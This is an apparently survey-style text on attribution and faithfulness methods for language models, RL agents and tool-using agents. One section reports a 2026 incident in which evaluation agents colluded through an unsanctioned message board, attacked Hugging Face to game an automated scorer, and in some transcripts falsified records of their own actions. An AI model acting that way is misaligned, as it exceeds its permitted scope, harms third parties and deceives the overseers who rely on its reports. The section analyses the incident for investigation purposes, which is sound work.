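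Substituting plausible words comes closest to on-manifold removal. A second language model supplies words that fit the gap, and the explanation method averages the model's output over them. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) compared this with substituting zero embeddings or a token for unknown words. When words were deleted in order of their scores, the deletion curve fell fastest for the scores based on plausible substitutes. Those scores also reflected that "bit" softens "disappointing". But the model must then run several times for every coalition.

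The method of leaving words out does not always matter much. *SyntaxShap* (2024) compared masking attention with inserting random tokens and found little difference on Mistral 7B. On GPT-2, random tokens made the explanations slightly less faithful. The explanation methods ranked the same either way, though the scores of individual words may have differed.

The reference point for Shapley values is the model's output when the whole prompt is dropped, so that none of the words are known. An empty text is still a valid input for a language model, which may respond with a greeting or a question. The word scores then add up to the difference between the output for the full prompt and this arbitrary reply.

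After removing part of a prompt, one can either calculate the new probability of the original answer or let the model write a new answer. Nguyen points out that these address different questions. Suppose a model answers "Paris", but without a certain sentence in the prompt it would write "The capital is Paris". The original answer has become less likely, but the new one means the same thing. Comparing the two answers shows this, but if the model chooses its words at random, the result can differ each time.

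### Random answers and the Shapley axioms

*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) argues that Shapley values lack a well-founded theory for open-ended text. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) develops part of such a theory by examining which Shapley axioms still hold when the model's answers are random. The coalition value is then the average score of one or more answers, using a score such as similarity to the answer for the full prompt.

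Completeness depends on using the same coalition value in every calculation. In the two-feature example from the beginning, the values are 0.2 with neither feature known, 0.6 with only A, 0.3 with only B and 0.9 with both. The value for A alone appears once in A's score and once in B's. Suppose the model writes a new answer each time, and this value comes out as 0.6 the first time and 0.7 the second. A still gets 0.5, but B gets

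$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.3 - 0.2) + (0.9 - 0.7)\big] = 0.15.$$

The scores now add up to 0.65 instead of 0.7.

Naudot and colleagues compare four variants. The first writes a new answer whenever a calculation needs a coalition value. The second caches each value, which means storing it and reusing it. The third slides a small window along the prompt. It calculates Shapley values for the features inside the window while keeping all the others, then averages each feature's scores over the windows. The fourth is leave-one-out. Their results are:

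| Variant | Completeness | Symmetry | Nullity |
|---|---|---|---|
| New answer each time | Can fail | Holds | Holds |
| Cached values | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Sliding window | Can fail | Can fail | Holds |
| Leave-one-out | Can fail | Holds | Holds |

The sliding window fails even without randomness because it never removes two distant features together. So two passages at opposite ends of a prompt get the same misleading scores as they do under leave-one-out.

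The Shapley guarantees are weaker than they seem when a model's answers are random. Nullity guarantees a feature a score of zero only if the measured values with and without it are equal in every coalition. A word that has no effect on the model can still get a nonzero score because the answers differ by chance. Caching doesn't prevent this, since the coalitions with and without the word are cached separately, each with its own random answer. Caching makes the scores add up for one set of answers, but another set could give different scores.

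Averaging several answers per coalition reduces this noise but doesn't guarantee completeness if the model draws new answers each time. Always choosing the most probable token removes the randomness if the system then gives the same answer whenever it gets the same input. All three axioms then hold for the full calculation, even without a cache. But the explanation applies to the model with this setting, which people may not use. Naudot and colleagues similarly point out that caching can make the model seem less random than it is. Another option is to score a fixed answer by its probability, which requires no sampling.

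They tested the variants on GPT-4.1 mini with descriptions of patients, treating each symptom as a feature. A coalition's value was the similarity between the model's diagnosis from the symptoms in that coalition and its diagnosis from all the symptoms. They then compared each variant's scores with the first variant's. The cached variant's scores stayed closest to the first variant's as the number of symptoms changed, the leave-one-out scores varied most, and the scores from a window of three symptoms were in between. Running time grew exponentially with the number of symptoms for the first two variants and roughly linearly for the others.

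A small window may therefore be a reasonable compromise for this task. But the first variant is random, so some of the disagreement with it is noise. Even if a method reproduced these Shapley values perfectly, the values might not be useful for understanding the diagnosis.

### What the coalitions cost

With $n$ features, the first variant needs $n \times 2^n$ answers and caching reduces this to $2^n$. A window of three needs eight answers per position, and leave-one-out needs $n + 1$ in total:

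| Features | New answer each time | Cached | Window of three | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,240 | 1,024 | 64 | 11 |
| 20 | 20,971,520 | 1,048,576 | 144 | 21 |

If one answer takes a second, explaining ten features takes almost three hours without caching and 17 minutes with it. Explaining twenty features takes 12 days even with caching. Averaging ten answers per coalition would multiply these times by ten.

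An agent's actions or predicted return can be explained using recorded states, but explaining its actual return requires new runs in which it lacks some features. To measure how much each input contributes to the drone's success rate, treating the whole depth image as one feature gives seven features and 128 coalitions. With 100 flights per coalition, the drone has to make 12,800 flights. The 20 flights that He and colleagues summarized lasted about 14 seconds on average, so this would take about 51 hours of flying. Even then, a success rate of 75% measured over 100 flights would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points, which could hide the contribution of a minor feature.

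A simulator can run faster than real time, but every additional feature doubles the number of flights.

### Learning the scores instead of calculating them

Beechey and Şimşek reduce this cost with FastSVERL, which trains neural networks to estimate the scores for all states at once. To explain behaviour, it uses two networks. The first estimates the coalition values. It receives a state in which a special value replaces the unknown features, and learns to predict the original agent's action probabilities:

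$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \mathbb{E}_{s,a,C}\Big[\big(\pi(s,a) - \hat v_{s,a}(C)\big)^2\Big].$$

The states $s$ come from the agent's experience, while the action $a$ and the set of known features $C$ are chosen at random. Unlike the agent, this network is trained on inputs that contain the special value, so it can learn what the value means. Several states can look the same when some features are hidden, and the prediction with the smallest squared error is then the average of their targets, which is the on-manifold coalition value. For the vehicle with neither feature known, the target for "turn right" is equally often 0 and 1, so the network learns to return 0.5.

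The second network estimates a score $\hat\phi_i$ for each feature, using the same regression as Kernel SHAP:

$$\mathcal{L}_2 = \mathbb{E}_{s,a,C}\Big[\big(\hat v_{s,a}(C) - \hat v_{s,a}(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in C} \hat\phi_i(s,a)\big)^2\Big].$$

Here, $C$ is never empty or complete, and the remaining coalitions occur in proportion to Kernel SHAP's weights. Nothing in this loss forces the scores to add up correctly, so a final step divides the shortfall equally among the $n$ features:

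$$\phi_i = \hat\phi_i + \frac{1}{n}\Big(\pi(s,a) - \hat v_{s,a}(\emptyset) - \sum_j \hat\phi_j\Big).$$

If the second network is perfectly trained, this correction gives the exact Shapley values, just as Kernel SHAP's regression did in the two-feature example. If the network is poorly trained, the correction still makes the scores add up, but they can be wrong, so completeness is not evidence of accuracy here.

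Explaining the actual return requires another network. Calculating the return separately for every state and every set of known features would mean solving $2^n$ problems per state, so FastSVERL trains one value function that takes the state to explain and the set of known features as additional inputs. Training reduces the squared difference between the function's estimate at each step and the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state.

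In the small version of Mastermind, where exact scores are available, the mean squared errors for the behaviour coalition values, the outcome coalition values and the outcome scores were all below 0.01. A mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical deviation of 0.1, which is large next to a score like 0.25 for a turn at a junction, so an error below 0.01 doesn't guarantee a precise explanation. Errors also accumulated, as the later networks were less accurate when trained on an earlier network's estimates than on exact values.

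In Hypercube, a grid world with an adjustable number of dimensions, the training needed for behaviour scores grew with the number of states but changed little when features were added and the number of states stayed fixed. In versions of Mastermind with 24, 30 and 36 features, the first network needed 1.1 to 1.3 million updates and the second 0.7 to 0.8 million, with no clear increase as features were added. The largest version has at least $2.8 \times 10^{11}$ states, so an exact explanation could require summing about $2 \times 10^{22}$ terms. For these games, Beechey and Şimşek could show only that training converged, not that the scores were accurate, because the second network can fit the first one's mistakes perfectly.

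#### Old data and changing policies

Sometimes the only available data come from earlier versions of the agent. FastSVERL then weights each recorded step by the current policy's probability of taking the recorded action, divided by the old policy's probability of taking it. If these probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, the step gets a weight of 3. In the small Mastermind game, this weighting reduced the error, but the results were still less accurate than with data from the current policy. The weights don't correct for differences in how often the two policies reach each state, and no weighting can supply states missing from the data.

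The networks can also learn alongside the agent, so that the explanations keep up with its changing policy. With only one or two network updates per agent update, the networks' errors rose sharply while the agent was improving fastest. With 10 or 50, the errors stayed relatively low. Explaining the agent during training is therefore possible in this game, but the networks need many more updates than the agent does.

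#### Doing without the first network

Beechey and Şimşek also propose leaving out the first network. Whenever the second network needs a coalition value, they randomly choose one state that matches the known features and use the action probability in that state. A single value can be far off, but the errors average out over many updates. In the small Mastermind game, this halved the total training time and was as accurate as using exact coalition values.

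Beechey and Şimşek describe this result as preliminary, and it depends on finding matching states. This is easy with only 53 states, but in a continuous environment the agent may never meet two states with exactly the same speed. They call estimating the distribution of states a key challenge for such environments. Without the first network, FastSVERL would still need a way to draw realistic states given the known features.

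### Explaining a copy of the agent

*ReShap* trains a simpler policy, called a surrogate, to imitate an agent. For Atari games, a convolutional network first reduces each stack of frames to 16 features. The method records the agent's action in every state the agent visits, then trains a decision tree, a linear regression or a logistic regression to predict the action from the features. The paper reports that the surrogates remain competitive at the games and that decision trees generally do best.

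The method also computes SHAP values for the features but doesn't use them to build the surrogates. A surrogate that plays well is therefore not evidence that the SHAP values are correct.

A surrogate can match an agent's actions without using the same inputs. If the distance on a road sign always corresponded to the direction of its arrow, a surrogate that used only the distance could match every turn of a vehicle that used only the arrow. The surrogate's rule would be easy to understand but would give the wrong reason for the vehicle's turns. Changing the distance but not the arrow might make the surrogate turn the other way while the vehicle's turn stayed the same. Testing both on altered states like this would reveal differences that don't appear in ordinary states.

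In an extreme case from *ReShap*, an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man chose the same action throughout the recorded episodes, so its SHAP values were close to zero. A surrogate that ignores the screen and always returns that action would imitate the agent perfectly in those episodes, but it wouldn't show why training produced this policy or whether the agent would ever act differently.

Small disagreements can also add up. If a surrogate chooses the same action as the agent 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it has only about a 37% chance of matching the agent on 100 actions in a row. *ReShap* therefore compares the surrogates' returns with the agent's as well as their individual actions. But equal returns don't guarantee that a surrogate and the agent act for the same reasons either, because different strategies can earn the same score.

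The problem disappears if the surrogate replaces the agent, because its rules are then the policy and reading them explains the actions directly. The meaning of the 16 features remains unclear, though, and a rule such as "move left if feature 7 is above 0.3" is hard to understand without knowing what feature 7 represents.

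## Explaining behaviour over many steps

Even a policy made of readable rules explains only one action at a time. People often want an explanation of a whole run, such as why a robot entered a laboratory or why an agent refunded an order. Adding up explanations of single actions doesn't provide this, because early actions determine which inputs the agent receives later.

### A run with a correct explanation for every step

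Suppose a robot delivers parcels to a lab, a workshop and an office, equally often. A screen at the start shows the destination and then goes dark, so the robot has to remember it. The lab and the workshop are locked, and a key in a cupboard on the left opens both. The office is open and lies to the right. On one run, the screen shows "lab":

| Step | Action | What gets the credit |
|---|---|---|
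| 1 | Turn left | "Lab" on the screen |
| 2 | Take the key | The key in view |
| 3 | Turn towards the lab at a second junction | The remembered destination |
| 4 | Unlock the door | The locked door and the key in hand |

Each row is correct for its own step, but the screen also affected the later steps. If it had shown "office", the robot would have turned right and never reached the key, the second junction or the lab door. Someone reading down the table could miss this and conclude that the screen mattered only for the first turn, and that the robot took the key simply because it saw one. Explaining the probability that the run ends in the lab captures the screen's wider effect, since the screen raises that probability from 1/3, the average over all destinations, to 1.

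At step 3, the camera image shows the same junction on trips to the lab and to the workshop, so no current input can explain the turn unless the memory is one of the SHAP players. When the memory is included, SHAP credits it with the turn, although it only passes on what the screen showed at step 1. The text a language model has already generated can hide the influence of the prompt in the same way.

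At step 1, the robot turns left to fetch a key it can't see yet, for a door it hasn't reached, so the reason for the turn doesn't appear in any input. A robot that had only learned to turn left whenever the screen shows "lab" would get the same score. Giving the robot the key at the start could distinguish the two, if there were also a shorter route to the lab that avoided the cupboard.

### Showing the moments that matter

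*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* covers more than 250 papers and sorts the methods by what they explain: a single action, a particular sequence of interactions or the whole policy. One way to explain a policy is to summarize it by showing a few selected moments from the agent's runs. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, describe several ways to select them. Dan Amir and Ofra Amir choose the states where the Q-values of the possible actions differ most:

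$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

For the vehicle that follows road signs, both turns at the first junction lead to a return of 8, so that state's importance is 0. At the second junction, the returns are 9 and −1, so its importance is 10. A summary would therefore show the second junction, which is also where the sign affects the actual return.

Huang and colleagues instead look for critical states, in which one action is clearly better than the others. If three actions have Q-values of 9, 8.9 and −1, the first measure (highest minus lowest) still gives 10, but the state is not critical because two of the actions are good. Sequeira and Gervasio select moments by how frequent, uncertain, predictable or contradictory they are, and show a sequence of states instead of a single one.

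Selecting moments by Q-values relies on the agent's own estimates, which can be wrong. If the Seaquest agent never learned that an empty oxygen gauge ends the game, its Q-values for surfacing and for staying underwater might be almost equal when the oxygen runs out. The summary would then omit the agent's most serious mistake. Viewers must also work out why the agent acted as it did, because the summary doesn't explain it.

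### Splitting an action's value by type of reward

Reward decomposition shows which expected gains and losses make an agent prefer one action to another. Juozapaitis and colleagues used it in 2019 to explain the decisions of reinforcement learning agents. The method divides the reward into meaningful types and predicts a separate return for each type $c$. Together they give the action's Q-value:

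$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a).$$

Suppose a drone has to choose between flying straight past a stone and flying around it, with these invented values:

| Type of reward | Straight | Around | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress towards the goal | 12 | 9 | −3 |
| Penalty for coming close to obstacles | −5 | −0.5 | +4.5 |
| Energy use | −1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | 6 | 7 | +1 |

The drone flies around the stone because the reduction in expected penalty outweighs the lost progress and extra energy. This explains the action by its expected consequences, which attributions to the current inputs can't do. The same kind of explanation could show that turning left is valuable for the delivery robot because of the later delivery.

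The parts add up only if they all predict returns for the policy the agent follows. If one part predicted returns for a drone that avoids obstacles above all else and another for a drone that flies straight to the goal, the predictions would be for two different flights.

Reward decomposition also requires a reward with separate types, so it can't be used for a game that rewards only winning. The parts are predictions, so the −5 may be a poor estimate of what would happen. They also don't show which region of the depth image led to the −5. Shapley values could show this if they were computed for the obstacle part alone.

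### The nearest situation with a different action

A counterfactual state is a slightly changed version of the current state in which the agent would choose a different action. In an example from Olson and colleagues, an agent playing Space Invaders moves left and shoots. In the counterfactual state, one enemy is gone and the agent moves right.

They create these states with a generative model trained on an existing agent's game screens and action probabilities. An encoder compresses the screen into a vector, and a generator rebuilds the screen from this vector and the action probabilities. When they trained only these two parts, the generator did not use the probabilities, because the vector already contained enough information to rebuild the screen. They therefore added a discriminator that predicts the action probabilities from the vector, and trained the encoder to make those predictions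 less accurate. This removes information about the choice of action from the vector.

To produce a counterfactual state, the method changes the agent's internal representation of the screen until it favours the other action. The generator then combines the new action probabilities with the original vector. Another autoencoder helps keep the changed representation realistic, because arbitrary changes often produce impossible screens.

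Olson and colleagues tested the generated counterfactual states on people who were not experts in machine learning. One study tested whether participants could tell the generated screens from real ones. In another, participants identified a flawed agent more effectively with counterfactual states than with no explanation or with a similar screen from the actual game.

A counterfactual state shows one change that is enough to alter the action, but other changes might alter it too. A generated screen that fits the new action probabilities doesn't guarantee that the agent will choose the new action, so it's worth running the agent on that screen to check. The method explains one decision at a time, and Olson and colleagues leave the long-term effects of a policy to future work. Counterfactual explanations are still under-represented in research on reinforcement learning, according to the survey,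 which covers papers up to 2024.

### Tools as players

Researchers can change a language-model agent's situation without an image generator by editing the text it receives. Such an agent writes text that can include calls to tools, such as a calculator or a search engine, and the results become part of its next input. Developers often train these models further with reinforcement learning. These agents are also generative models, so each action is a generated text that can change all later inputs.

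Horovicz (2025), in *AgentSHAP*, treats the agent's tools as players. As with the captioning model, the explained quantity is the similarity between two embeddings, here of the agent's answer with a subset of the tools and its answer with all of them. Eight tools have 256 subsets, and Horovicz estimates the scores from about 130 of them.

One test gave GPT-4o-mini a calculator, a stock-price tool, a Wikipedia search and four irrelevant tools, such as one for playing music. The tool that suited the question had an average score of 0.53, compared with 0.07 for the irrelevant tools, and it ranked first for six of seven questions. Removing the highest-scoring tool reduced the similarity to the original answer by 0.67 on average, while removing the lowest-scoring one reduced it by 0.05. This difference is weak evidence of faithfulness, because the scores are calculated from the same similarity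 measure, and that calculation already includes removing each tool on its own.

AgentSHAP could still give a high score to a faulty calculator that led to a wrong answer, just as TracLLM could to a malicious passage. AgentSHAP also explains only single answers and ignores the order in which the agent calls its tools, so its scores don't show when a search result leads the agent to use the calculator.

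### Messages and memories

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, explain an agent's final action by its history, which consists of messages, tool results, memories and the agent's own thoughts. They reveal these components to the model in their original order and measure how much each one raises the log-probability of the final action $a$:

$$g_i = \log p(a \mid C_1, \dots, C_i) - \log p(a \mid C_1, \dots, C_{i-1}).$$

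In one example, a customer asks about a delayed shipment and the agent issues a refund. The strongest influence on this decision was a memory that earlier refunds had received high ratings. A search for errors would have found nothing, because every tool worked and the customer might well be pleased.

These gains add up to the total change in log-probability after the first component, but they use only one of the orders that a Shapley value averages over. The earlier of two memories would get almost all the credit if either alone made a refund likely, whereas the later one would if the refund required both. The agent's own thoughts also get credit. In another example, an agent that was supposed to encourage frugality recommended a $1,000 chair. The largest gain came from a user's report that an expensive laptop had paid off. The agent's next message, which retrieved this experience, also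 had a large gain, although it mostly passed on the user's influence. When it traces influence through a conversation, *Tokengeist* (2026) therefore distinguishes text supplied from outside, text generated by the model and tool results.

Qian and colleagues tested their method on eight runs they had constructed. Within the most influential components, they scored each sentence by how much removing it lowered the action's log-probability and how well it supported the action on its own. In 93.75% of cases, the top sentence was one that all five human annotators had marked, compared with 81.25% for leave-one-out. These percentages equal 15 and 13 out of 16, so the difference may come from only two cases. The annotators judged which sentences *should* have mattered, and these aren't necessarily the ones that influenced the model.

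*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) offers a much larger test set, with more than 1,300 annotated runs. Each run has one component marked as the primary cause of the agent's behaviour, and some runs with unsafe actions also have a marked chain of components that carried the influence further. In the delivery example, the screen would be the primary cause, and the key and the memory would belong to the chain. Language models produced the labels with human review, so they are useful for comparing methods but are not experimental proof of what caused each action.

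### Rerunning an agent from an earlier step

In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) looks for the steps responsible for a failure by rerunning the agent. The method keeps everything before a given step, lets the agent choose again at that step and continues the run. Repeating this many times shows how often the failure still occurs.

Suppose an agent looks up an order, decides to refund it and then calls the refund tool. If it would decide on a refund only 30% of the time, restarting at the decision lowers the probability of a refund from 100% to 30%. Restarting at the lookup has the same effect because the agent must make the decision again. Restarting at the tool call leaves the probability at 100%. Shah's rule selects the latest step with a clear effect, which is the decision.

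This rule can mislead when a failure needs two mistakes. Shah tested such a case with artificial steps, so he knew the correct answer. The players are the steps, and the coalition value is the probability of failure when the steps in $S$ keep their original actions and the agent chooses the others again:

$$v(S) = P(\text{failure} \mid S \text{ kept}).$$

The total effect he gives, 0.91, corresponds to a 30% chance that each step goes wrong again when redrawn. With neither mistake kept, the run fails with probability $0.3^2 = 0.09$. With one kept, it fails with probability 0.3, and with both it always fails. Each mistake therefore has a Shapley value of

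$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.3 - 0.09) + (1 - 0.3)\big] = 0.455.$$

Shah's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two mistakes and about 0 for a third, unrelated step. By contrast, restarting at the first mistake redraws both and lowers the failure probability by 0.91, while restarting at the second lowers it by 0.70. These effects add up to 1.61, far more than the total of 0.91, and the rule would pick out only the second mistake.

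Shah does not cache coalition values, giving up guaranteed completeness so that the estimates don't look more certain than they are. His tests used artificial steps and simulated tools, so they don't show how well the method works on real failures. Rerunning a real refund a hundred times would also require a safe copy of the payment system.

### Dividing a reward to train a model

Shapley values can also help train a language model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns from people's preferences to score texts, and the language model then learns to write texts that score highly. The language model usually receives this reward only at the end of the text, which makes it hard to learn which parts were good.

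Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, divide this reward among the words, phrases or sentences of the finished text. The coalition value is the reward model's score when the text contains only some of these parts, with blanks in place of the others. Suppose a review consists of "The plot is slow" and "The ending is wonderful". The first sentence alone scores −1, the second alone scores 4, and both together score 2. With a score of 0 for an empty text, the Shapley values are

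$$\text{first: } \tfrac{1}{2}\big[-1 + (2-4)\big] = -1.5, \qquad \text{second: } \tfrac{1}{2}\big[4 + (2+1)\big] = 3.5.$$

During training, the model receives −1.5 after the first sentence and 3.5 after the second, which gives it more specific feedback. The total is still 2, so without discounting, the policy with the highest expected reward stays the same. To limit the number of evaluations, Cao and colleagues group related parts and use Owen values, a variant of Shapley values for players in groups.

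They compared SCAR with the usual reward at the end and with an equal reward for every token:

| Task | Reward at the end | Equal rewards | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Following instructions | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

The numbers are average scores from the reward model. Another language model chose SCAR's summaries over those from the usual training in 61.2% of comparisons, and SCAR's answers to instructions in 56.3%.

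SCAR's scores explain how the reward model scored a finished text, not why the language model wrote it. In one review, the word "moving" received the highest score, 4.0. To find out why the language model produced that word, one would explain its log-probability, with the prompt and perhaps the prefix as players. The training results don't prove that the scores are accurate either, because credit can help a model learn without matching what influenced its behaviour, as an explanation must. Splitting the reward equally also preserves the total, and it beat the usual method on two tasks without identifying any good or bad words.

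The blanks also bring back the problem of unfamiliar inputs. Zhang (2025), in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, criticizes earlier methods for using a reward model to score partial texts unlike its training data, and presents SCAR as a solution. But SCAR also scores partial texts, which the original SCAR paper lists as a limitation. This limitation is especially serious for rewards that only check a final answer, as in mathematics.

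### The motives of 1,200 agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated with help from Redwood Research. Among other things, it tried to determine what the agents' reasoning was and how it changed during the incident.

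According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers. Agents recognized that the attack was outside their task, but they joined because they expected it to help the group cheat the scorer and because they were generally inclined to help other agents.

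METR inferred the agents' motives from what they wrote, rather than from experiments that changed their supposed reasons. The evidence was more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. This was far too much text for people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to search and summarize it. They found errors in those agents' work and could not rule out others. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of their own actions, although the cases METR found were small tests.

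Attribution could have added such experiments by explaining the probability that an agent joins the attack, which is a number, unlike a motive. Investigators could take a transcript from just before an agent joined, copy the situation into a sealed simulation and let the model continue many times. They could then remove the other agents' requests for help, or tell the agent how the scorer worked, and see how often it still joined. If the two changes were treated as players, Shapley values would divide the change in probability between the two reasons.

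These reasons are hard to tell apart from the existing records. Of the 533 agents that had used the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined, leaving few that didn't for comparison. Rerunning the agents would have been difficult because about 95% of those involved were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated, so METR could not query it. METR had access to the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and to 122 of its transcripts from the message board, but results from that model might not apply to the internal one.

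An experiment that started just before the attack could also miss an earlier cause. METR found that many agents had received impossible tasks, which led them to look for ways to cheat and thereby discover the message board. A message inviting an agent to join might receive most of the attribution for its next action, as the visible key did for the robot. Giving similar agents only solvable tasks from the start would show how much the impossible ones mattered.

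None of these experiments would explain how training made the agents inclined to cheat or to help each other, a question outside the scope of METR's investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether such behaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs. The players would then be parts of the training process, and the strongest test would be to leave one out, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour returned.

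## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Retraining a model without part of its data is a strong test of an explanation, but it usually requires too much computation. Most tests keep the model as it is and change its input.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation represents a model's behaviour for a particular input. It is easy to confuse with three other properties:

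- Plausibility: the explanation looks right to a person. A heat map that covers a tumour is plausible even if the model relied on something else in the scan.
- Completeness: the scores add up correctly, which wrong scores can do too.
- Usefulness: the explanation helps someone predict, correct or supervise the model. A faithful list of 100,000 pixel scores may help nobody.

### Deletion and insertion curves

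Deletion and insertion tests, like those Nguyen ran on tokens, plot the explained quantity as parts of the input are removed or added. Deletion removes the highest-scoring parts first. If the scores are faithful, the quantity should fall quickly, so a small area under the curve is good. Insertion starts with an empty input and adds the highest-scoring parts first, which should make the quantity rise quickly, so a large area is good.

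Suppose a heat map ranks the four regions of a photograph in the order A, B, C, D. With invented class probabilities, the curves might be:

| Regions deleted or inserted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, A first | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Insertion, A first | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.325 for deletion and 0.70 for insertion. A map with the opposite ranking would get 0.70 for deletion and 0.325 for insertion, because deleting D first produces the same pictures as inserting A first, in reverse order.

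The two tests can give conflicting results for a correct map. If image regions A and B show the same object and either is enough to recognize it, deleting A changes nothing, so the deletion curve starts flat, but inserting A raises the probability at once. Both tests also ignore the sizes of the scores, which may be one reason Nguyen found only a weak link between their results and completeness.

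### Curves for a text or an agent

For generated text, a test can either re-score the original answer or let the model write a new one. *Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) re-scores the original. It tests heat maps for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that answers questions about images, by deleting pixels and measuring the average log-probability of the original answer's tokens. It then rescales the result using the values for a blank image and for the full image.

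Averaging over tokens can hide a large effect on one token. If deleting a dog from a photograph lowers the log-probability of "dog" by 5 and leaves the other 19 caption tokens unchanged, the average falls by only 0.25. Unfamiliar inputs are also a problem here. On one of the datasets, the original answer was less likely with the top 5% of the pixels restored than with a blank image, for all seven kinds of map compared.

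For an agent, the curve can plot either the probability of an action or the return. At the first junction on the road-sign route, both turns are equally good, so the sign would look important in a deletion test based on actions but not in one based on returns. A curve based on returns also requires new runs. For example, a curve with 20 points and 100 runs per point requires 2,000 runs.

### Four ways to hide part of a breast scan

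Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much deletion results depend on what replaces the deleted parts. They trained a classifier on a set of 1,022 breast MRI scans to tell whether a scan had no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. It classified 57% of the 116 test scans correctly.

They hid patches in four ways. Three replaced a patch with black, with white or with the darkest value in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, stopped the rest of the network from reading the patch. These are the areas under the deletion curves, where lower is better:

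| Order of deletion | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Gradient Attention Rollout combines gradients with attention weights from all layers. HiResCAM is a version of Grad-CAM that multiplies each activation by its own gradient instead of the channel's average gradient.

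HiResCAM did clearly better than a random order with attention masking (0.417 against 0.512), but no better with black patches. Black patches in random places already removed most of the model's confidence, which may be why the order hardly mattered. The replacement values for black and white were outside the range of the test scans.

Poolpol and colleagues also stress that the best two methods changed order. But the two methods' 95% confidence intervals overlap in every column, so the data do not show that either is better. The researchers prefer attention masking partly because it separates the methods more clearly, which is useful but does not prove that the resulting order is right.

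The maps' appearance was a poor indicator of these results. In the malignant scan shown, every map for the predicted class highlighted the lesion, even though the methods' average deletion scores differed widely.

Comparing Grad-CAM with attention maps can also be unfair because only Grad-CAM explains a particular class. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all three classes, its deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than the 0.407 for last-layer attention weights. They also replaced the ReLU with absolute gradients in this version, so the averaging may not account for the whole change. A comparison for image generators would be similarly unfair if it set a gradient map for one word against attention averaged over the whole prompt.

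### Three criteria, three winners

Even with a fixed way of removing features, reasonable criteria can contradict each other. Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four features and an output of 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three explanations:

| Scores of the four features | Error for single removals (low is good) | Loss when only the top two stay (low is good) | Loss when the top two go (high is good) |
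|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The error is the average squared difference between a feature's score and the effect of removing that feature. The first explanation's scores exactly match the effects of removing each feature individually, but its top two features alone give an output of only 1. The second explanation is best at finding features that work on their own, and the third is best at finding features whose joint removal lowers the output most. A different explanation is best on each criterion, even though all the calculations are correct.

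Shanklin and colleagues conclude that calling an explanation "faithful" doesn't specify what it claims. They describe each of eight published criteria by the inputs it compares, the response that counts in the explanation's favour, and the way it combines the results. These choices then have to be justified by the purpose of the explanation.

They illustrate this with reasons for refusing a loan. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Missed payments raise it by 3 and recent credit applications by 2.5. The Shapley values are 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, so a notice with two reasons lists the missed payments and the applications. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the credit-use figure were wrong, the notice would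 give the applicant no reason to check it. Changing one factor at a time fails in the opposite case, where either factor alone is enough for the penalty, because correcting just one leaves the score unchanged. Leave-one-out fails in the same way with passages.

The scans and the four-feature model don't involve generative models or agents, so applying these results to them requires an argument. The reversals in the four-feature example require only a number that depends on which inputs are present. The log-probability of a text, an action probability and a return are all such numbers, so the same reversals can occur with them, though nobody has shown how often they do. There is direct evidence that the choice of replacement matters for agents, since Huber and colleagues' rankings of Atari maps changed between black and random screens.

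### Scrambling the model

Randomization checks change the model instead of the input. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced the random-weights test that Huber and colleagues later ran on Atari agents. In a second check, Adebayo's team compared maps from a model trained on randomly shuffled labels with maps from one trained on the correct labels. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, which keeps only positive signals on the way back through the network, largely traced the edges in the photograph and produced similar maps even after the team randomized the weights in the upper layers.

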